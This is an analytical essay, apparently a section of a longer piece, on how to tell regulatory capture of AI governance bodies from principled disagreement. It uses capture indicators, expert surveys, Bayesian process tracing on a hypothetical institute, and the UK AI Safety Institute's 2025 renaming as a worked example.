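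This matters for AI because governments depend on AI companies for access to their newest models and often for an explanation of how the models work. A sign of such dependence is that an agency adopts the industry's own measurements or has nobody who can check them. One way to tell dependence from capture is to look at what the agency does when it could become less dependent. The SEC let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had, and in return it gained new powers to oversee them. Kwak reports that the SEC made essentially no use of these powers. Complexity can explain why the SEC relied on the banks' models, but it explains less convincingly why the SEC did so little to check them.

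*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) shows why influence and useful information are hard to separate. In its mathematical model, an industry can spend resources to shift what a regulator wants, and only some of these efforts also produce information that improves the policy. The industry has more reason to produce that information if doing so also wins the regulator over. A government that made its regulators immune to influence would therefore lose some of the information.

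A simple calculation, separate from Tai's own model, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an institute has to decide what share of its budget to spend on testing companies' models, and the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. Then

expected harm = (bias)² + (typical random error)²,

with both measured in percentage points. *Bias* is how far the institute leans toward the companies on average.

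- Without the companies' information, the institute has no bias but a typical random error of 20 points: 0² + 20² = 400.
- The companies' information cuts the random error to 10 points, but contact with them creates a bias of 10 points: 10² + 10² = 200.
- If the bias were 20 points instead: 20² + 10² = 500.

The institute gains from the contact as long as the bias stays below about 17 points. It would do even better with a director who started out leaning 10 points against the companies, because the companies' influence would cancel her bias and leave an expected harm of 0² + 10² = 100. Tai similarly concludes that a government does best with a regulator who is open to influence that brings information, but who starts out more opposed to the industry than the government is.

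A company can't refute a charge of bias by showing that the information it gave a governance body was valuable. Even if the bias is proved, the body might not have decided better without the company.

### From regulators to agendas and coalitions

Much of this research concerns agencies with a statute and a long series of decisions. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires regulation to be directed away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and at such an agency a researcher can look for that pattern across hundreds of rulings. A summit may change its agenda once a year, and a coalition may change its priorities only once. With so few decisions, statistical patterns are of little help, and anyone alleging capture has to rely on documents and witnesses. There may also be no statute, in which case they have to compare the decisions with another stated benchmark, such as the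 aims the members agreed on.

Carpenter and Moss allow that labor unions or activists can also capture regulation, since they may value safety or the environment more than the public does. In AI governance, the stronger party could be a ministry, a funder or a larger ally, and what counts as improper pressure differs between them. A ministry may be entitled to redirect an institute it pays for. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when it comes through elections and legislation than when an agency starts it. By the same reasoning, a change that a government announced to voters is less likely to be capture than one that officials arranged privately. A funder may also choose what to pay for, but it has more power over a group with no other donors. An ally has power because it can leave, so the relevant evidence is whether it threatened to leave and whether the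 other members could have carried on without it.

The hardest case is an issue that never reaches the agenda. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by preventing decisions as well as by winning them. If a company discourages anyone from making a proposal, there may be no record of its influence, as there would be if the proposal had been voted down. Members of a coalition may drop a topic without being asked, because they can guess how their largest funder would react. The sociologist Steven Lukes, on whom Leach draws, wrote about power that shapes what people believe their interests are. Where that has happened, people would express sincere agreement even in their private letters.

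A sound claim of capture needs at least one person who tried to raise the missing issue, or one document from which somebody removed it. The absence of such evidence is not a sign that the capture worked well. The most likely places to find this evidence are successive drafts of an agenda, lists of rejected speakers and interviews with former staff. If a body avoids a topic that similar bodies without the same funder discuss, the funder becomes a more plausible explanation, though the body may simply be leaving the topic to the others.

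### A table of indicators

Carpenter complained in his ProMarket article that nobody had settled on the measurements and warning signs that identify capture. The indicators below are therefore a working list drawn from the cases above, and no single indicator is enough to prove capture.

| Indicator | What it shows | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger party gained from the shift | A motive | Groups with opposing interests wanted the same shift |
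| The party wrote down a plan to change the priorities | Intent | It never acted on the plan, or the change was already under way |
| A payment, job offer or threat came shortly before the shift | A means of pressure | The officials already held the same position, or colleagues with nothing at stake agreed with them |
| The body broke its own rules in the party's favor | A departure from its standard | It made the same exception for others |
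| Nearly all the information came from one side | An opportunity to steer the decision | The body looked for other sources and checked the claims independently |
| Officials privately expressed sympathy or admiration for the party | Shared identity or status | They held the same views before the contact, and apply them when the party loses by it |
| The body could not check the party's technical claims | Dependence | It hired its own specialists and used independent tests as they became available |
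| A topic disappeared from a draft after the party objected | Action, and probably an effect | Other members objected for their own reasons, or another forum had taken the topic over |
| Similar bodies without the same funder or ally kept the topic | A possible cause of the difference | The bodies had divided the work between them, or had different mandates |

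## Ruling out principled disagreement

An official who shares an AI company's priorities, meets its staff often and relies on its data matches several indicators of capture. But she may have reached her view honestly, on grounds her critics reject. That would be principled disagreement, which accusers have to rule out before they attribute a change in priorities to capture. They should first question their own suspicion, because people who lose a policy fight are more likely to believe it was rigged.

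### Who calls a process captured

Yackee (2022) tested that tendency in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*. Wallach had criticized her earlier work for inferring capture without a benchmark. This time, Yackee asked interest groups that had taken part in 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether they would call the process captured, rather than trying to measure capture herself. She gave them all the same definition, so they weren't simply using the word in different ways.

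Groups involved in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it had been captured, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it had. Yackee suggests that some groups may use the label to discredit a rule they dislike.

When the winners and losers disagree about the same process, at least one group is mistaken, but the study can't identify which. If an industry had captured a rule, the losers would be right to say so, and the winners would have a motive to deny it. The study also covers a single agency with formal procedures, and people who attend summits or depend on grants may behave differently.

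The finding does affect how much weight an accusation deserves as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that losers allege capture in 60% of captured processes and 40% of legitimate ones, while winners do so in 20% and 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 for a loser's complaint and 4 for a winner's admission. Someone who starts with a 20% belief in capture should move to about 27% after the complaint, but to 50% after the admission. An investigator should therefore look for people who got the agenda they wanted and still say the process was unfair.

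### How the camps describe one another

Researchers on present harms often describe catastrophic risk as hype or a distraction. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that existential concerns have often "eclipsed the long list of material harms arising from corporate AI control." The evidence for distraction in general is thin. These researchers' better argument is that the victims of present harms already exist, and governments could help them by enforcing existing laws, without first agreeing on a forecast. The AI Now Institute quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who said during the 2023 AI summit in Britain that present threats "to many people, also feel existential."

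Advocates of safety rules describe the turn toward innovation as a retreat. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules in the hope that leading the world in AI will make them secure. He accepts that AI creates real problems for national security but argues for stronger rules in response. Governments that fear each other's progress will all remove safeguards, and he doubts that this makes any of them more competitive. The AI Now Institute also objects to the attack on regulation, so people who dispute each other's priorities can agree about this danger.

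Some officials and investors call safety warnings a bid for regulatory capture, meant to bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* makes a related argument, in which even honest warnings could produce an agency that serves somebody else's ends. An agency set up only to prevent catastrophes from advanced models would face pressure from interest groups and politicians, and its staff could "gradually become regulators of downstream AI use more broadly."

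thezvi replies that AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about existential risk, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that used fear as marketing would presumably want them to talk. This is a good defense of the employees, but a weaker one of the companies, since executives might want to spread alarm while controlling exactly how much.

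Development advocates call the safety agenda a rich-country concern, as in the paper on the United Nations Global Digital Compact. Their most persuasive argument is about who set that agenda. Countries where few people use AI would bear some of the harm from slower access, so they have a claim to a say in any agenda that accepts slower access for the sake of safety.

These accusations can make researchers seem to fight more than they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. A language model scored each paper on how much it discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers barely engaged with the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers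 did so more often than safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%).

The exact figures are uncertain because the model's scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments, so the second comparison wasn't independent. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough to matter for claims of capture. If a governance body staffed by safety researchers never mentions discrimination, the reason may be that people in their field seldom discuss it, rather than that someone removed the topic.

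### "AI safety" as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques to hold off binding rules. Such accusations usually come from a rival field, but Yew and Judge both have posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at Berkeley.

They divide the tactic into two types. A company can use technology to avoid existing law, for example by encrypting messages so that it can't read them and so can't hand them to a regulator. It can also use technology to influence future law. Their main example is evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI model can do. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows a dangerous capability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises, but too new to support legislation. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,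 wrote that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." More research makes the tests more respectable, which strengthens the case for relying on the promises.

Yew and Judge say they aren't arguing that the techniques fail to protect people. A company can be right that a test is useful, or that its science is immature, even if it gains by saying so. Yew and Judge show that companies have a motive and have made the argument, but they have less evidence that it changed the law. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final act exempts much of it. Google may have influenced that exemption, but lawmakers might have granted it anyway.

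Yew and Judge's account, in which companies use safety work to avoid regulation, conflicts with the charge that companies stoke fear to obtain it. If Yew and Judge are right, companies should praise voluntary standards and oppose binding rules. Companies that want regulation to burden smaller rivals should support binding rules. California's SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a useful case because it applied only to the largest developers. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the industry fought it, which fits Yew and Judge's account better. But a single state bill can't decide the matter, since a company might oppose it and still hope for a federal law more to its liking.

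### What the camps disagree about

Interests explain only part of these differences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that money and competition contribute to the divide between ethics and safety researchers, but that calling them the sole cause would be simplistic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that safety researchers treat aligning AI with human values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. In a budget dispute, it helps to ask separately about probabilities, time horizons, the moral weight of future people and trust in institutions.

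In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI, in episodes up to March 2026, to find where opposing arguments diverged. For existential risk, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the others were settled. On average, 40.1% of the roots in a pair concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values.

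The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. Disputes about AI companions involved values more often, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real.

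Values may matter more in AI governance than these figures suggest. The podcast guests were arguing about how dangerous AI is, whereas a governance body has to decide how much of its budget should go to that danger rather than to other harms. Koçak and colleagues also analyze only the reasons people express, so their analysis can't distinguish a speaker who was protecting a salary from one who wasn't.

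**Time horizons.** Suppose the invented institute's catastrophe can't happen for ten years, because the necessary AI doesn't exist yet, and then has a yearly probability of 0.1%. From then on its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, while the continuing harm causes 2,000 a year throughout. Over a horizon of *T* years, the catastrophe has the larger expected toll only when

10,000 × (*T* − 10) > 2,000 × *T*, that is, *T* > 12.5 years.

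An official who plans five years ahead will therefore rank the two harms differently from one who plans thirty years ahead, even if they agree on all the probabilities.

**Future people.** Now suppose the danger is extinction, with a yearly probability of one in 10 million. Among the 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year, less than the continuing harm. But extinction would also prevent future lives. If it prevented 800 billion of them, the expected loss would be another 80,000 lives a year. Someone who gives a future life 1.5% of the weight of a present one would add 1,200 to the 800 and rank the two harms equally, while someone who gives future lives no weight would put the continuing harm first. No test of an AI model could settle how much weight future lives should get.

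People also disagree about which institutions to trust. A person can accept that catastrophe is likely and still oppose a new agency because they expect it to drift from its purpose, as Hyperdimensional does. Yew and Judge are wary of leaving the problem to companies that write their own standards. Past agencies and voluntary schemes offer some evidence about both fears, so this disagreement is partly factual.

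To find out which of these differences matter, an investigator can ask each side to write down its assumptions and then change them one at a time. If a different probability would lead an official back to the old ranking, further evidence might settle the dispute. If no assumption she is willing to defend leads to the new ranking, principled disagreement is a much less plausible explanation for it.

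### A survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation.

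The clusters overlapped, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also found that many experts didn't know the safety literature. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

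That explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. When Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, their opinions hardly changed, though a short reading gives people much less knowledge than familiarity with a subject does.

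Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. No more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that also funded the survey. On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Both safety researchers and industry staff held views that suited their jobs, but the survey can't show whether they chose their jobs because of those views or came to hold them through their work.

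### Tests for sincerity and independence

**Did the person hold the view before the money or alliance came?** A dated article, talk or letter can show this. It should date from before people could expect the money, not just before the grant, because applicants adjust to what they think a funder wants. James Weldon Johnson's 1924 recommendations, which listed school funding last, predate the Garland Fund's decision to design its own programs. But he was already writing for a funder whose preferences he knew, so the recommendations are imperfect evidence. People who entered the field after the money arrived may have no earlier record, and that shouldn't count against them.

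**Do people who gain nothing from the view also hold it?** In Field's survey, academics averaged 3.95 out of five and industry staff 3.71 when rating the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Concern therefore isn't confined to people paid to work on safety. This test is less useful for judging a particular person's motives, because a lobbyist may hold forth only for the fee even when the opinion is reasonable and many disinterested people share it.

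**Has the person given something up for the view?** thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He said he had enjoyed the work. Giving up a good job is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right, or that executives who issue similar warnings are sincere.

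Companies have a more mixed record. The AI Now Institute points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. It also accuses Anthropic of wavering over SB 1047, which the company first opposed and then said probably did more good than harm. The Altman example is more damaging because his support weakened when a specific rule was under consideration. Anthropic's change is harder to interpret because legislators had amended the bill before the company shifted its position. In both cases, it would help to know whether the company had backed any other binding rule that would have cost it money.

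**Does the view change with evidence?** People who expect AI to progress gradually can say beforehand what kind of sudden jump would change their minds. If that jump happens and they find a new reason for the same conclusion, they may hold it for reasons other than evidence. It is also suspicious when a view changes with the politics. The AI Now Institute says that companies' support for guardrails declined as power in Washington shifted toward deregulation, and nothing in the evidence about AI risk explains that timing.

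Moral views need a different check because new data may give no reason to change them. An investigator can ask whether people still apply their moral values when those values support the other side's priorities. For example, someone who puts present victims first should also care about the present victims of cyberattacks, even though cyberattacks usually appear on the catastrophic-risk agenda.

### Selection and unfair means

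Everyone involved can pass these tests even when money has changed the agenda. Suppose that of 100 researchers who advise governments, 20 care most about catastrophic risk and 80 about broader harms. A funder gives long-term grants to 16 of the 20 and to none of the 80. In each group, half of those without a grant eventually leave for other work. That leaves 18 researchers who care most about catastrophe (the 16 with grants and 2 others) and 40 who care most about broader harms. The first group's share of the advisers has risen from 20% to 31%, although nobody changed their mind or said anything they didn't believe.

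The same arithmetic would apply if the funder preferred broader harms, or if it were a company. Yew and Judge describe how trade groups for chicken and meat producers paid for research that put the cost of proposed farming rules above $1 billion over five years. The groups didn't need to corrupt an economist if they could find one who already expected the rules to be expensive.

Supporting people one agrees with is normal in philanthropy and politics, so selection isn't improper in itself, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting majority as independent evidence. If a governance body in the example changed its priorities because "more experts now worry about catastrophe", it would be responding to the funder's choices. To detect this, an investigator would need to know who was refused funding, who left the field, and whether grantees kept their funding after disagreeing with the funder.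 Surveys of the people who remain can't show this.

Even a sincere funder can capture an agenda. The weaker side's reason for changing its priorities matters more than the funder's motives. If its members were persuaded and could have refused, principled agreement is a good explanation. If they still preferred the old ranking and gave way to avoid losing their budget, the change doesn't reflect their own judgment, even if the funder acted in good faith.

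People can also cheat for a cause they believe in. Suppose the institute's director is convinced that the catastrophe deserves more money, and she withholds a report on the continuing harm until after the board votes. She could pass all four tests of sincerity, and her estimate of the danger might even be correct. But the board would have decided without information she owed it, so by the standard of fair procedure the shift would be illegitimate until the board had seen the report and voted again.

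## Combining the evidence into a judgement

An investigator often has conflicting clues. For example, a ministry may have gained from a change in priorities, but the officials who made the change seem sincere. Political scientists weigh such clues by *process tracing*, which means testing rival explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. The method works even for a body that has changed its priorities only once.

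Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse trainer named John Straker. He describes four kinds of test:

- An explanation has to pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, so Holmes couldn't rule him out on that ground. A claim that a ministry captured an institute would fail a hoop test if the institute had made its decision before the ministry had any power over it.
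- Passing a *smoking-gun test* nearly proves an explanation, while failing does it little harm. A letter in which the ministry orders the change would be a smoking gun, but many ministries would give the order by telephone.
- A *straw in the wind* is a weak clue. Straker had a bill for an expensive dress in his pocket, which hints at money trouble.
- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single clues rarely do this, so investigators usually have to combine several.

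The same clue can belong to more than one category. Simpson's timid manner clears him if a timid man could never commit a savage murder, but otherwise it's only a straw in the wind. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would replace the categories with an estimate of each clue's likelihood ratio, because evidence supports an explanation by degrees. The ratio is very high for a smoking gun and close to zero for a failed hoop test.

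### The closed team

Suppose an institute has a team that studies loss of control, the danger that people will become unable to direct or stop an AI system. A ministry takes over the institute's funding, and the institute soon drops the team. The institute's remit is to follow the evidence about risk unless the elected government publicly gives it a different remit.

One explanation for the closure is justified updating, in which the institute learned that its money would do more good elsewhere. The other is capture, in which the ministry brought about the closure for its own ends, without any such grounds. Before looking at the details, an investigator puts the odds of capture against updating at 1 to 3, a 25% probability of capture. She then finds three clues and estimates how probable each would be under the two explanations. All the figures are hypothetical.

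| Clue | Probability under capture | Probability under updating | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry benefits from the closure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The decision record cites no new evidence | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| The work moves to another body with equal funding | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The ministry's benefit is weak evidence of capture because funders often gain something from a cut, whatever the reason for it. The thin record is stronger evidence, since officials who had learned something important would usually write it down. The transfer counts against capture, because a ministry that wanted the work stopped would rarely let another body continue it on the same budget.

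Bayes' rule, applied earlier to test results, is simplest here in the form of odds. The investigator multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio:

(1/3) × 1.5 × 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.4375

Odds of 0.4375 to 1 equal a probability of 0.4375 / 1.4375, or about 30%. Together, the three clues have raised her estimate only slightly, from 25%. An accuser who left out the transfer would have reached 64%.

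She then obtains the funding agreement, which makes the money conditional on closing the team. She thinks there was a 0.3 chance of finding such a document under capture and a 0.02 chance under updating, a ratio of 15:

0.4375 × 15 = 6.5625, a probability of about 87%.

Someone else might reasonably start from different odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the probability of capture would be 13% without the document and 69% with it. Starting from even odds, it would be 57% and 95%. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own odds. Here the combined ratio is about 1.3 without the document and 20 with it.

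### A third explanation

Perhaps a newly elected government cares less about loss of control than about fraud and jobs, and told the ministry to redirect the institute. If it announced the new remit publicly, this would be a legitimate change of values. Suppose the investigator initially thought this explanation was as likely as capture.

| | Capture | Justified updating | Change of values |
|---|---|---|---|
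| Starting weight | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ministry benefits | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No new evidence in the record | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Work moves with equal funding | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight × the three probabilities | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| **Probability after three clues** | **19%** | **43%** | **38%** |
| Funding conditional on closure | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| **Probability with the document** | **46%** | **7%** | **47%** |

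A record without new evidence still counts heavily against updating. But it hardly helps distinguish capture from a change of values (0.7 against 0.8), because a government that has changed its values has no reason to cite evidence about risk. The funding agreement doesn't distinguish them well either, since an elected government may also put its instructions in one. The probability of capture given the same document, which seemed to be 87%, is now 46%.

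To tell capture from a change of values, the investigator needs a different kind of clue. Suppose she finds that the winning party had promised the new priorities in its election manifesto. If such a promise has a 0.4 chance of appearing under a change of values and a 0.05 chance under either of the other explanations, the probability of capture falls to 11%.

Fairfield and Charman faced the same problem when analysing Chile's 2005 abolition of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president had publicly challenged it to act on its talk about inequality. Members of the governing coalition told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony 1,000 times more likely under her explanation than under one that credited Chile's consensual party system, because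 that system hadn't changed. But they judged it only about twice as likely as under a third explanation, in which the right's supporters had less money at stake by 2005.

The table treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, but Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutual exclusivity exceedingly rare in social science. For example, the government might have asked for a modest change of emphasis, and ministry officials might have used the request to get rid of a team that embarrassed them. Fairfield and Charman would list such mixtures as separate explanations, which is logically sound but requires the investigator to estimate many more probabilities.

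Honest mistake also belongs on the list of explanations, since the institute's managers may have misunderstood the team's work when they closed it. The calculation divides 100% among the explanations the investigator has named, so leaving one out raises the probabilities of the others. Grouping the alternatives as "not capture" doesn't solve this, because nobody can estimate how probable a clue would be under such a mixture.

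### How the numbers can mislead

Nobody has data on how often innocent funders make their money conditional on closing a team. If the chance under updating were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the document's ratio would fall to 3, and the probability of capture in the calculation with two explanations would fall from 87% to 57%.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) shows how large such differences can become. In its invented example, a researcher has twelve clues about why a democracy collapsed. Nine point to scheming elites, including a secret memo, and three point to weak institutions. If each ordinary clue has a ratio of 5 and the memo has a ratio of 50, the evidence favors the elites by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees on which explanation each clue supports, but uses ratios of 1.5 for the ordinary clues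 and 2 for the memo, gets about 15 to 1.

Experts can differ widely over a single clue. In "Silver Blaze", the lameness of some sheep suggests that Straker had been practicing an operation to injure the horse. Collier classifies this clue as a straw in the wind. According to López and colleagues, Fairfield and Charman classify it in their later book as a smoking gun, with a ratio of 1,000.

López and colleagues propose counting clues instead of guessing their strength. They assume that if an explanation is right, more than half of all the evidence that could be found would favor it, and that if its rival is right, no more than half would. They then calculate how probable the observed count is under each assumption, averaging over the shares that assumption allows. If nine of twelve clues favor the explanation, that count is about 21 times more likely if the explanation is right than if its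 rival is. The ratio falls to 2.7 if the rival's average is replaced with the share that best fits the count, which is exactly half.

Counting clues avoids some arbitrary numbers, but it gives a press release as much weight as a funding agreement unless someone decides otherwise. One of the published studies that López and colleagues reanalyzed examined whether Norwegian policymakers reformed social benefits in 2019 because they felt legally obliged to or because they wanted to avoid being taken to court. The evidence included a letter that explicitly gave the threat of litigation as the reason. When every clue counted once, the ratio in favor of the threat was 4.2, but it was 0.83, slightly favoring legal obligation, under the assumption most favorable to that explanation. When the letter counted as ten clues, the two ratios rose to 277 and 21, so the verdict still depended on someone's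 judgment of how much weight to give the letter.

Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that numbers can hide ambiguity behind false precision. The best reply, which Bennett (2022) credits to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys in *A Seminal Achievement*, is that researchers have to make these judgments anyway, and the calculation opens those judgments to criticism. But readers can't criticize a bare "87%", so this defense works only if the investigator publishes her estimates and shows how changing them affects the result.

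### Clues that repeat one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation. Suppose three newspapers report that the ministry demanded the closure, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. An investigator who starts from odds of 1 to 3 and multiplies by all three ratios reaches a probability of 90%. But if all three reporters relied on the same former employee, their reports amount to one clue, and the probability should be 50%.

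Subtler connections between clues also matter. In the twelve-clue example, López and colleagues find that a correlation of just 0.02 between every pair of clues cuts the ratio from 21 to 14, and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it to 2.2.

The evidence from the closed team may have the same problem. The calculation assumed a 0.2 chance that a record of justified updating would cite no new evidence. But if the institute dropped the team because another body was better placed to do the work, its record might describe the transfer and cite no new evidence. Once the investigator knows about the transfer, she should perhaps raise that chance to 0.5. The clue's ratio then falls from 3.5 to 1.4, and the probability of capture before she finds the funding agreement falls from 30% to 15%.

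A one-sided search also distorts the result. If the investigator interviews only the team's former members, she'll probably collect many accurate clues that favor capture and few that favor anything else.

### What a missing document means

Suppose the investigator searched everywhere a funding condition could have been and found none. This is weak evidence against capture. She had a 0.7 chance of finding nothing under capture and a 0.98 chance under updating. The ratio is about 0.71, which lowers the probability of capture from 30% to 23%.

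If the ministry would have refused to release its files whether its agenda had been captured or legitimately reprioritized, its refusal is not evidence for either explanation.

A gap in the record can still be suspicious. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) advise researchers to work out first how the people involved decide whether to leave traces of what they did. The lack of minutes for the board meeting that closed the team is a clue if the institute takes minutes at every other board meeting, but not if it rarely takes them. Deleting files ahead of the normal schedule is even more suspicious, although the officials may have been hiding a different embarrassment.

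### Records to look for first

The most useful records are those whose contents would differ most between the explanations that remain:

- **Funding conditions.** The signed agreement shows whether the money depended on the closure. Earlier versions and covering letters may show who asked for the condition, and whether ministers knew about it.
- **Drafts of the decision.** Dated drafts show when the team disappeared from the plan and whose comments came just before. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, treats detailed features of an outcome as evidence of its cause. If the final plan repeats an odd phrase or an exact staffing figure from a ministry letter, the ministry probably influenced it, unless the institute had supplied the phrase or figure in the first place.
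- **Meeting logs.** These provide a hoop test. If complete logs of calls and meetings show no contact before the decision, direct pressure becomes very unlikely, though the institute could still have guessed what its new funder wanted. A meeting by itself proves little, because funders and the bodies they pay meet all the time.
- **Dissenting memos.** An objection from inside the institute is most useful together with the reply. Managers might have answered with evidence about risk, with the government's new remit, or with a warning about losing the budget, and each answer favors a different explanation.

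Interviews can fill gaps, but Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as the fact that a person made a claim, not as the truth of the claim. A team leader who lost her job might blame the ministry whichever explanation is true. A memo she wrote before the closure is better evidence, because she had less reason then to explain a defeat.

### When the verdict is "not shown"

At a 30% probability, capture is less likely than not, but it is not ruled out. The right verdict is that capture has not been shown, which is different from finding that the closure was legitimate. The same verdict applies at 46%, where a change of values explains the evidence equally well. It can apply even at 87%, if a critic could defend an estimate that lowers the probability to 57%.

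The standard of proof should depend on what the investigator's verdict will be used to justify. A 30% chance of capture is ample reason to request the funding agreement, but a poor reason to make a public accusation or cut the institute's budget. The investigator should set the threshold before she weighs the evidence, for the same reason that she chose the benchmark before looking at who gained. If the evidence falls short, she can still report what she has established, for instance that the ministry made its money conditional on the closure, and name the record most likely to resolve what remains uncertain.

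## Worked example: the UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Some critics thought the government was abandoning people whom AI already harmed, while others feared it had stopped preparing for AI that nobody could control. The institute's work since then supports only the first complaint.

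### The remit before and after Munich

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. They described the same range of risks to Parliament that month in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2023).

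The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four "evaluation priorities" that early tests would probably cover:

1. Dangerous uses, such as hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and large disinformation campaigns.
2. Effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
3. Weaknesses in the safeguards that companies build into their models.
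4. Loss of control, for example through AI systems that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

The paper put both safety and security in scope. Matt Clifford, who had worked on the Bletchley summit, also told MPs that unacceptable bias was a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The UK government's 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risk. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home office, the interior ministry. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its model Claude could improve public services. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

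Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He added that his department would deal with bias elsewhere. In a written statement the same day (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he described the new name as a better fit for "the priorities they have always focussed on."

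Kyle was right that security had always been a priority, but bias had been one too. A department spokesperson went further, telling UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute." That is false of the written remit, since the founding paper lists biased outputs and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". It could still be roughly true of the staff's actual work, because a body can list a subject and assign hardly anyone to it.

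### What the critics objected to

*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, an article in The Independent, quotes Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI. He objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope with no clear plan to address it elsewhere. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such cases could turn the public against the technology.

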